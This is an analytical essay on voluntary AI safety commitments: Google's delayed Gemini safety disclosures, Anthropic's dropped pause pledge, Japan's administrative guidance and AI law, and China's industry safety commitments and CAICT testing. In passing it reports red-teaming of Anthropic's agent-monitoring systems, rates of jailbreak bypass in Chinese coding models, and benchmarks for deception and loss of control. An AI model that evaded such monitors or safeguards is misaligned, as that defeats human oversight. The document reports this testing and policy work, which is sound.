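Zhipu's grade shows why small differences between grades should not be given too much weight. The company has no framework, but the reviewers gave it some credit for signing relevant commitments and having a safety team. The institute also campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can build in the safety controls they need. For these reasons, the letter grades are best treated as informed opinion. The last column is less open to dispute because it is based on the companies' own documents. It shows that anyone outside management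 can rarely stop a release.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit, and described it as experimental. Within days it opened the model to users of its free chatbot, before it had published a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. It published details of the tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April.

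In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They complained that the safety information had come more than a month late and that Google had referred to outside testers without naming them or saying whether any were government bodies. They asked Google to set a timetable for publishing its evaluations in future.

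Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and several private testers, which it named. It had explained in April that it tests experimental models before releasing them but publishes the model card when the model becomes generally available. However, Google acknowledged that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after 25 March.

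Read literally, the Seoul text supports Google's position on timing. Companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on their models, but the text sets no date for the report. A company that tests in February, releases in March and reports in April has kept both promises. The parliamentarians had a stronger case about the testers, because companies had also promised to explhow outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risk, "if at all", and for five months Google had not clearly done so. But the text sets no deadline for that explanation either, so Google could say that its answer in August fulfilled the promise.

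The parliamentarians' reading fits the purpose of the commitment better, because safety information is most useful before millions of people have the model, when critics could still persuade a company to delay. Google's defence also relies heavily on the word "experimental". If a company can offer a model to the general public and postpone the report by calling the release an experiment, it decides when its duty begins. The commitments appoint nobody to choose between the two readings, and the dispute ended with each side repeating its own. The 60 signatures had some effect, since Google named its testers, but it took a public campaign to get information that Google could have included in one sentence of the model card.

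### Anthropic's third version

The year after the dispute with Google over what a promise meant, another dispute arose over whether Anthropic's promise still existed. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many later frameworks. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. But the first version allowed a loosening in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer, and from October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic would now take its competitors' position into account when considering a pause, and would not pause without a significant lead over them.

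Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. In 2023 it had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar requirements, but governments had moved slowly. It had also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

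The policy also added some outside scrutiny. In version 3.2, dated April 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. About once a year, it will commission a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether those procedures improved safety. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, must both approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major part. Some of the scrutiny has been substantial. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reporting in early 2026, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, finding several new vulnerabilities.

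Critics think Anthropic gave up the most important part of the policy. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The critics worry that if every company makes its caution depend on its competitors' caution, each can use the others as a reason to continue, and none will stop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

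Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious. If the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that stops alone does worst and doesn't make its rival any safer. But if it is closer to a Stag Hunt, a firm pledge gives rivals a reason to be careful too, and withdrawing the pledge removes that reason. Anthropic is in effect assuming that its rivals would not have followed its example. It may be right, but the pledge was never tested.

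Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023. It knew then that it had competitors and that they might not stop, and it made an exception only for an extreme emergency. By 2026 the models were more dangerous and a pause would have been a greater sacrifice, but the pledge was meant for those circumstances. Anthropic reasonably hoped that governments would act in the meantime, but it had not made the pledge conditional on their doing so.

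Other companies have loosened their frameworks too. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its own safeguards more protective than theirs. The institute's reviewers say that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has weakened its own. These four are among the six signatories whose frameworks had contained thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

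### Promises that their authors can rewrite

Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment depends on how one reads the clause on evolving approaches. On one reading, Anthropic did what the commitments allow, because the clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one on not developing or deploying a model, and Anthropic published its changes with reasons. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it meets an outcome but not whether it meets it. A company that goes ahead with a risk above its own threshold because a competitor is doing the same has not kept the risk below the threshold. But it can avoid this objection by changing the threshold first, since the text lets companies define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", which might include what competitors have released.

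A company that is free to rewrite a promise may do so when that costs less than keeping it. Suppose that keeping the promise would cost $30 million, and that exposure of a secret breach would destroy $100 million of goodwill. If the company instead announces a new policy and explains it well, it might lose only $20 million of goodwill. It would then rewrite the promise, however good the inspectors are, because they can only detect breaches of the version in force. These figures are invented, but the smaller loss is plausible, since the institute still ranked Anthropic first of the nine companies five months after version 3.0.

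Such a promise can still constrain a company a little, because the company has to either follow the current version or change it in public, where critics can compare the two texts. This is why the weakening of the pause pledges is so well documented, while outsiders know little about how companies guard their model weights. Having a public text also makes a quiet breach on a busy release day harder to excuse. This may be enough for ordinary, undemanding duties such as publishing test results, but it is not enough for a duty to stop in the middle of a race, because the company has the most reason to rewrite that promise when others most need it to be kept.

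A few changes would make it harder for a company to rewrite its safety framework. The company could promise six months' notice before weakening any safeguard, or apply the old version to every model whose training had already begun. It could also give an outside body a veto over changes. Anthropic's requirement for approval by its trust is a modest step in this direction, though it covers only particular decisions and the trust is part of the company's own structure. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but still let them decide what the frameworks contain.

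### The thresholds that governments did not set

At Seoul, governments planned to seek common minimum thresholds, which would have stopped companies from weakening their frameworks below a set level, however often they rewrote them. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union aimed to agree on shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that these governments would develop proposals with companies and researchers for discussion before the Paris summit.

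The Paris summit produced no such minimum. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment, jobs and public-interest uses of AI. Its closing declaration set no thresholds for severe risk, and Britain, which had helped broker the Seoul commitments, declined to sign it, as did the United States. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recounts specialists' discussions of the problem around the summit. Some thought frontier systems were too new and too general for anyone to estimate their risks as engineers do for nuclear plants, because there was little record of past accidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when it began to discuss thresholds.

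The New Delhi summit of February 2026 moved further from the question of what a company should do when a model is too dangerous to release. Companies there made new voluntary commitments to share anonymised data about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. Both may be useful, especially to countries whose languages developers have neglected, but neither addresses that question. Anthropic's new policy took effect the week after the summit.

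## Administrative guidance and AI in Japan

The governments at Seoul collected promises from 16 companies at once and left each to interpret its own. Japanese ministries have long worked differently. An official asks a company, or every company in an industry, to do something no law requires, and keeps asking until it happens. Lawyers call this *gyōsei shidō*, or administrative guidance. Officials in other countries do similar things, and Chinese regulators summon companies to interviews backed by much stronger powers. But Japanese courts have spent decades working out when such a request is in effect an order.

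### How a request becomes hard to refuse

In 1965 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked Japan's steelmakers to cut production because prices were falling. Sumitomo Metals refused. No law required it to comply, but MITI controlled how much coking coal each steelmaker could import. The ministry threatened to restrict Sumitomo's coal imports, and Sumitomo gave in.

Most guidance is less dramatic but works in much the same way. An official asks a company, often in private, to do something within the ministry's field. The company then considers what else it needs from the ministry, such as permits, public contracts, or early information about new rules. It knows that it will deal with the same officials for years, and that they can retaliate for a refusal later, in an unrelated matter, without mentioning it. If the company still refuses, the ministry can publish its name,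 and customers and business partners may avoid it.

Suppose that complying with an official request would cost a company ¥300 million. The company applies for five permits a year, and each month's delay to a permit costs it ¥40 million. If it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a month's delay by 20 percentage points, it expects to lose ¥8 million on each application, or ¥400 million over ten years. It therefore complies, even though no official has threatened anything. A company that needs only one permit in those ten years expects to lose ¥8 million, so it refuses. These invented figures illustrate why guidance may work well on a Japanese bank but badly on an AI developer in California that needs hardly any Japanese permits.

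Culture is another explanation. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, who helped draft the government's AI guidelines for business, said in Transformer's *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy* that Japanese companies often obey government directives that are not legally binding. She added that major organisations usually help make the rules, which gives them a reason to follow them. Both explanations may be true of domestic companies, but they are hard to tell apart because obeying out of habit looks the same as obeying out of caution. Neither gives much reason to expect foreign companies to follow non-binding directives.

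### Two disputes over buildings

The leading court cases concern builders. Shiono (1982) explains in *Administrative Guidance in Japan (Gyosei-Shido)* that an agency approves a building plan if it meets the requirements of the Building Standards Law, but the building can still cause conflict. For example, a tall block of flats may leave the neighbours' houses in shade.

In October 1972 a developer asked Tokyo's government to confirm that a planned block in Shinagawa met the building standards. Neighbours objected, so officials urged the developer to reach an agreement with them and withheld the confirmation while they negotiated. After months of talks, on 1 March 1973, the developer filed a formal complaint about the delay. It then paid the neighbours, got its confirmation in April, and sued Tokyo for its losses.

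The Supreme Court ruled in July 1985 that officials may hold back a confirmation while the applicant is cooperating voluntarily. Further delay is unlawful once the applicant has sincerely and clearly refused to keep cooperating, unless the refusal would offend society's sense of justice. Tokyo was therefore liable for the delay after the complaint but not for the months before it. The ruling protects a developer that refuses openly but does little for one that keeps negotiating because it fears how officials will treat its next application.

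The second case involved Musashino, a city in western Tokyo. New housing was filling its schools, and in 1971 it adopted guidelines that asked developers of larger projects to contribute to the cost of new schools. The guidelines also allowed the city to refuse water and sewerage to developers that did not comply, and it had refused them to at least one. Another builder asked the city to waive its contribution. The city refused, and the builder paid about ¥15 million and later sued to recover it. In February 1993 the Supreme Court held that the city had gone beyond guidance and used public power unlawfully. Contributions were supposed to be voluntary, but developers could hardly sell flats without running water, so the city had in effect compelled the payment.

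### What the Administrative Procedure Act forbids

Later in 1993 the Diet, Japan's parliament, put similar principles into a statute. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), as translated by Japanese Law Translation, defines administrative guidance as an act "seeking certain actions or inactions on the part of specified persons" to achieve an aim within the authority's jurisdiction. The definition excludes dispositions, which are formal exercises of public authority such as granting or revoking a licence.

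Article 32 contains the two most important rules. Officials must bear in mind that guidance depends solely on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and they must not treat anyone worse for refusing. Other articles restrict particular kinds of pressure. If an applicant says it will not comply with a request to change or withdraw its application, officials must not obstruct the applicant by continuing to press. An authority that cannot use a licensing power, or does not intend to, must not force compliance by hinting that it could.

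An official must also state the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it, and must put these in writing if the recipient asks, unless there is a special administrative obstacle. An official who mentions a licensing power must identify the legal provision, its requirements and why the case meets them. If an authority wants the same thing from several companies, it must normally publish common guidelines beforehand. A company that receives guidance to correct a breach of law can ask the authority to suspend it if the guidance is based on a statute but does not meet that statute's requirements.

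These rules make the crude forms of pressure risky for officials, but leave subtler ones.

| Source of pressure | What the Act rules out | What is hard to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Blocking an application, or hinting at a power that the authority will not use | A slow review of a later application, for a plausible reason |
| Public contracts | Excluding a company because it refused | Preferring a rival on grounds of quality |
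| Information and access | Cutting a company off because it refused | Consulting it less often |
| Publicity | Publishing its name as a punishment | Publishing facts that the public has reason to know |

To win a case, the company has to prove why the official acted, and the official controls most of the evidence.

The Act also has two large exceptions. Its rules on guidance do not apply to local governments, although the Supreme Court's rulings do, and both of those cases involved local governments. The rules also do not apply to guidance given for the direct purpose of collecting information that officials need for their work. For example, Article 32 forbids the Cabinet Office to punish an AI developer for refusing a request to block certain images, but the article does not apply if the office only asks how the developer's filters work, even though the developer may have no legal duty to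 answer.

### Consent or coercion

Scholars disagree about whether companies that follow guidance have really consented. John Haley, in *Authority Without Power* (1991), argues that Japanese officials have wide authority but few means of compulsion, so they must negotiate. On this view guidance is a sign of weakness, and a company that objects strongly can often get better terms. Michael Young, writing in the *Columbia Law Review* in 1984, saw value in the building cases in particular, because officials brought developers and neighbours together to settle conflicts that the building code ignored. Guidance also has an obvious attraction in AI, because an official can change a request within days as circumstances change, while amending a statute may take years.

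Frank Upham is more critical in *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan* (1987). He argues that informal methods keep disputes away from the courts and leave officials in control of policy. A bargain made in a ministry's office may suit both the ministry and the company, but outsiders cannot see what the company conceded or what it got in return.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a company that refuses guidance can get to a judge in time. Japanese courts normally annul only dispositions, which do not include guidance. The Shinagawa developer could sue for damages, but only after it had lost the time and paid the neighbours. The Supreme Court relaxed this rule in 2005, in a case about a prefectural governor who had recommended that a doctor abandon plans for a new hospital. Ignoring the recommendation would almost certainly have excluded the hospital from the public health insurance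 system, without which few hospitals can survive. The court therefore let the doctor challenge the recommendation directly.

Upham's account seems more convincing where a company depends on one authority for something essential, such as water or insurance payments, while Haley's fits better where the company has alternatives. Most large AI developers have alternatives in Japan, so the more serious worry is that they may ignore guidance.

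### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI law centres on guidance. In December 2024 a government panel recommended legislation so that officials could ask domestic and foreign companies for information, find the causes of serious incidents and give guidance. According to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024), the panel wanted legal regulation only where officials could not expect companies to act voluntarily. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September.

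The Act has 28 articles, but according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers' newsletter *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), only Article 7 really addresses companies. It requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local government measures. Under Article 16, the state gathers information about AI development and use, and analyses cases in which improper purposes or methods have led to violations of people's rights. Based on its findings, it gives companies guidance, advice and information, and takes "other necessary measures". When the government introduced the bill, Jiji Press' *悪質事業者、国が調査・公表＝政府、ＡＩ法案を国会提出* reported that these measures could include publishing the names of the worst offenders.

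There is no fine for refusing any of this. The government left penalties out to avoid hindering innovation, Jiji Press reported. The Cabinet Office's summary of the Act, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), cites as background that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many of its people were anxious about it. Yoshinaga told Transformer that Japanese companies would not try to innovate if they faced hard laws from the start, because the culture treats mistakes as shameful. Other laws still apply, so someone who makes a defamatory deepfake can face a defamation claim even without an AI law.

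These are reasonable arguments for being lenient with a Japanese manufacturer that is nervous about using a chatbot. They are weaker for the few companies that build frontier models, which hardly need encouragement to innovate, but the Act treats both groups the same. Article 16 also refers to violations of rights that have already occurred. This suits deepfakes and copyright better than a model that might help someone build a weapon, because a government worried about such a model would want to ask questions before anyone was hurt.

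### OpenAI's Sora 2 and xAI's Grok

The first prominent request came within weeks of the Act taking full effect. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, and users quickly filled its app with clips of well-known anime characters. Rights holders who objected had to opt out. On 10 October, the minister Minoru Kiuchi disclosed that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to do anything that might infringe copyright. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, wanted OpenAI to seek rights holders' permission first, and mentioned the Act as a possible next step if the company did not act voluntarily.

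OpenAI did change course, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced on 3 October that rights holders would get more detailed control over the use of their characters. This was a week before Kiuchi spoke publicly, and American film studios were also complaining. Japan's request may have added to the pressure, but the timing makes it hard to credit the request with the change.

Outsiders could check part of the result by testing whether Sora refused to generate a famous character, but they could not check what OpenAI had used to train the model, which was a large part of the Japanese publishers' complaint. Seventeen publishing companies denounced the app in late 2025 and warned of legal action, according to CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount*, so any changes OpenAI had made by then had not satisfied them.

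A more serious case followed in January 2026, when people were using X's chatbot Grok, made by xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. On 6 January the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that the government would assess sexual deepfakes under the AI law (The Japan News, *Government to Investigate Sexual Deepfake Issue*, 2026). The Cabinet Office then asked X to stop Grok from producing such images. In mid-January the minister in charge of AI, Kimi Onoda, said that the government would consider every option if matters did not improve.

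At about the same time, X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom, which can impose large fines, had opened an investigation. Japan had asked for much the same thing as countries with stronger regulatory powers, so nobody outside X can say how much Japan's request contributed to the decision. Users could test the restrictions themselves, and Reuters reporters who did so later in January still obtained sexualised images of real people.

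In both cases officials asked for a visible change in a product's behavior, so outsiders could detect non-compliance fairly easily. Compliance with a request to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release would be harder to check, because the evidence would be inside the company.

### Asking every developer to report

Japan has also asked many companies at once to publish information. In August 2026 the government adopted a code on training data and intellectual property, based on the AI law. A developer that accepts all or part of the code notifies the government and describes on its website what kinds of data it used and how it collected them, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. Under certain conditions it must also answer users and rights holders who ask whether the data include material that could lead to infringement. The code also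 covers foreign companies that offer services in Japan. It is not binding. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* describes the approach as "comply or explain", meaning that a company follows the code or says publicly why it will not.

A company's explanation can be useful even if the company refuses to comply, because rights holders learn which companies to press. But if a company neither complies nor explains, the government can only ask again.

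Japan had already promoted a broader version of this idea abroad. As G7 president in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, and on 30 October that year the G7 leaders published a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. Many of the code's 11 actions resemble the White House commitments of three months earlier, including testing for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations, sharing information about incidents, securing model weights, and labelling AI-generated content. The code also asks developers to protect personal data and intellectual property. It is voluntary, and the G7 created no body to enforce it.

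For more than a year nobody had a standard way to see what companies were doing about the code. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body best known for economic statistics, launched a reporting framework. A developer answers a common questionnaire on seven subjects:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
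- reporting publicly on its systems
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
- marking the origin of content
- researching safety
- advancing human and global interests

The OECD publishes the answers online. The first 20 organisations reported in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank.

The OECD does not audit the answers, so a two-day external test and one lasting several weeks could look much the same in a report. The answer about the longer test might be more detailed, but a good writer could make the difference less noticeable.

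In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of these first reports. It found that organisations used a wide range of methods to evaluate risk, with the large technology companies describing the more advanced ones, and that few other organisations had made much progress on tools for marking AI-generated content. The analysis helps smaller developers learn what their peers do, but it is limited as evidence about the industry because participation was voluntary and developers with little to show had good reason to stay out. The reports also have no baseline from before the code, so they cannot show whether the code changed any organisation's practice.

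The framework does make companies easier to compare than the White House commitments did, because they all answer the same questions. Under the White House commitments, researchers had to search blog posts and technical reports for evidence. If companies report again, readers can also see what has changed. A false answer would be a specific public statement that a journalist or former employee could contradict.

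### From requests to orders

In October 2025 Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Transformer that Japan might keep its approach or introduce penalties, depending on how well companies cooperated. In 2026 a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party recommended that the government consider penalties. According to CoinGeek, the panel thought the law left officials few ways to act against companies that ignored requests for information or failed to deal with harmful outputs.

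That October the Cabinet Office convened a working group of seven academics, lawyers and business representatives. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) describes its meetings. One member thought that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places but not in others, and that some disclosure might now need binding rules. Another asked whether officials could demand a report when there was only a risk of harm. Members also worried that rules that could not be enforced abroad would mainly burden Japanese companies. In November the group heard from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the developers the rules would bind had some say in them.

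On 27 November 2026 the government presented the outline of a bill. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which draws on several Japanese and foreign reports, providers of the most capable services would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. They would also have to tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it. In the draft, the government reportedly admits that some providers had not cooperated with investigations under the existing law.

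The government would still start with guidance. If a provider's filter let through instructions for attacking a power grid, for example, the government would recommend a correction. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, the government would order it to act. The provider could be penalized only if it breached that order or refused a demand for a report. Other AI services would generally remain under the voluntary approach.

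This arrangement meets some of Upham's objections to guidance, because a company that disagrees with a recommendation can wait for a formal order and contest the order. It also gives a recommendation some force with a foreign developer that needs nothing else from a Japanese ministry. The draft gives no figure for the penalty, but Nikkei, a business newspaper, reported a maximum of ¥100 million, or about $627,000. A fine of that size would do little to persuade a company facing the $30 million launch delay in the earlier example to comply, even if it were certain to be caught. Most of the pressure would have to come from the publicity of defying an order or the prospect of losing Japanese customers.

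Detecting violations may be harder than penalising them, because a duty to report helps only if the company recognises the danger and reports it truthfully. The draft leaves open whether officials should be able to inspect a company's premises, but proposes limits on that power if the Diet creates it. Japan's AI Safety Institute might carry out technical investigations. Developers can still decline to answer until the Diet passes the bill, which the government plans to submit in 2027 after a public consultation.

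## State-steered safety commitments in China

Chinese regulators have far more power over AI developers than Japanese ministries do, but China's best-known agreement on AI safety is also voluntary. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), six promises about how they build, test and run AI systems. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom, both state-owned, also signed. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was not among the signatories.

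The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the commitments, although the preamble presents them as industry self-regulation. CAICT worked through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that the ministry guides. CAICT provides the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. CAICT has since collected the companies' accounts of how they keep their commitments, and it tests Chinese models for safety.

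### The Chinese text compared with Seoul's

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found enough shared wording to think that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The creators of the Seoul text had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Singer sees a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration. MiniMax and 01.AI likewise joined the Seoul commitments two months after signing the Chinese text.

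| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources, and review internal governance | Name a leader for AI safety and set up a specialised team |
| Risk assessment | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life | Manage risks throughout a model's life, with no special attention to severe ones |
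| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain why | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold | Nothing |
| Testing | Red-team internally and externally | Red-team before each release or update, with no mention of outside testers |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, test infrastructure for weaknesses |
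| Open-source models | Nothing specific | Adopt "appropriate" safety measures |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework and explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks |
| Deadline | February 2025 for the framework | None |

The Chinese text is more demanding in some respects. A signatory can't excuse itself on the grounds that its models are behind the frontier, as a Seoul signatory might, and it has to test updates as well as new models. Computer Weekly reported that the Seoul text lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The Chinese text has no such exception, though its signatories commit to publishing less.

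The Chinese text leaves out the thresholds and the duty to stop, which were the main additions at Seoul. Its phrase for "realistic" baselines roughly means baselines that suit a company's actual needs, and it sets no consequence for a model that falls short of them. Under this text, the company in the earlier example, whose new model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, must look for such dangers and have procedures for reducing them. It could then apply whatever safeguards it thought realistic, warn of the remaining risk in its service agreement and release the model.

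Singer suggests an economic reason for the omission: the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines might have looked too restrictive. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a domestic model for such thresholds. Their framework set red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and several other dangers. A companion report assessed 18 leading models against those lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). A revised version of the commitments, presented at the same conference, still contained no thresholds.

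### What the companies disclosed

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, and that July it published 43 examples from 18 companies on a website. By January 2026 the commitments had 22 signatories, according to CAICT's AI safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The five new signatories were Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo and ZTE, which mostly make phones, network equipment or security products.

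The examples cover safety team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans, but Concordia AI found them relatively generic, with little detail on what each company does. If 18 companies had each reported on all six commitments, there would have been at least 108 entries, but there are 43 summaries. Wang and colleagues scored each company that signed the White House commitments, but an outsider couldn't do the same for these signatories from the summaries.

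CAICT's 2026 report is more specific about a few signatories. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risk. A Tencent laboratory built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform. These measures are useful, but they are ordinary compliance and cybersecurity. The report uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rather than anything from a signatory, as its example of how a company should decide which frontier risks to accept.

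The report also says that in large companies, AI safety usually belongs to one business unit, which struggles to coordinate the technical, legal and research departments that would have to change their work. CAICT describes this as a small department trying to move a large group. A company can therefore keep its promise to set up a safety team without giving the team much influence, which is the kind of gap between formal structure and practice that Meyer and Rowan described. CAICT has no obvious reason to exaggerate this difficulty, since it runs the scheme and thanks Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile for help with the report.

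### The disputed text of July 2025

The revised version appeared on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT presented it with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, on behalf of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) counts CnAISDA among the world's few dedicated AI safety institutes. The association began work around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing research bodies and had no staff or budget of its own when the paper was written.

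The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth also commits companies to assessing how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings, but does not specify which misuses or settings. A seventh covers international cooperation.

Elmgren and colleagues describe this as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. Others read it as the alliance's plan for future work, which companies could hardly have signed yet. They also say that DeepSeek had recently helped report on the original commitments.

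CAICT's documents fit the work-plan reading better. Its statement from the conference, reposted by the Chinese security site Secrss (2025), contains no list of signatories and names disclosure and testing as the next steps. CAICT's 2026 report counts the 22 signatories under the 2024 text and mentions the later text separately. The misunderstanding is still understandable, because in the preamble an unspecified "we" solemnly promises to treat the text as a code of conduct. Little can be inferred about DeepSeek from its absence from a list that CAICT did not publish. However, neither document shows that any company accepted the new clause on high-risk misuse, which is the closest the Chinese commitments come to the main concern of the Seoul commitments.

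### Tests and revisions since then

In November 2025 CAICT published full results for 15 open-source coding models from three signatories: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to bypass their safeguards.

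CAICT would not have published these figures if it only wanted to flatter national champions. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that it reports most of its results anonymously. This keeps customers and critics from learning which companies scored badly, although the ministry can presumably find out. Companies also register for the tests themselves and receive certificates afterwards, so those with the worst problems can avoid being tested.

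CAICT's view of severe risks has changed quickly. In November 2025 it ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the potential harm very severe but unlikely to occur soon. In February 2026 it released a new version of its safety benchmark that added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these additions, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

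The alliance has meanwhile gathered separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, which thirteen companies signed in early February 2026. CAICT has been slower to check the earlier commitments. Its January report still treats testing whether companies' disclosures are true as future work for the industry.

Individual companies showed signs of change later in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. It also reported that Moonshot was curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence. Moonshot was not among the 22 signatories, so companies evidently have reasons other than these commitments to take such steps.

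### How the state can press a company

The commitments set no penalty for a company that ignores them. But companies depend on the state in so many other ways that a request from a ministry's think tank may be hard to refuse, much as administrative guidance is in Japan.

A Chinese AI developer's most immediate need is permission to operate. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Officials can also order changes to a service or suspend it after its launch. In 2025 the CAC ran special campaigns against the misuse of AI and against problems with platforms' algorithms.

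Officials can summon a company's managers to a regulatory interview, or *yuetan*, to set out a problem and demand a correction. In March 2021 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security interviewed 11 companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, about deepfakes and voice-chat apps. The agencies told the companies to assess their own security risks and to report any new feature that could mobilise the public. Managers have good reason to take an interview seriously. In November 2020 financial regulators interviewed Jack Ma and two executives of Ant Group, his financial technology company. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, part of a share sale worth about $34 billion.

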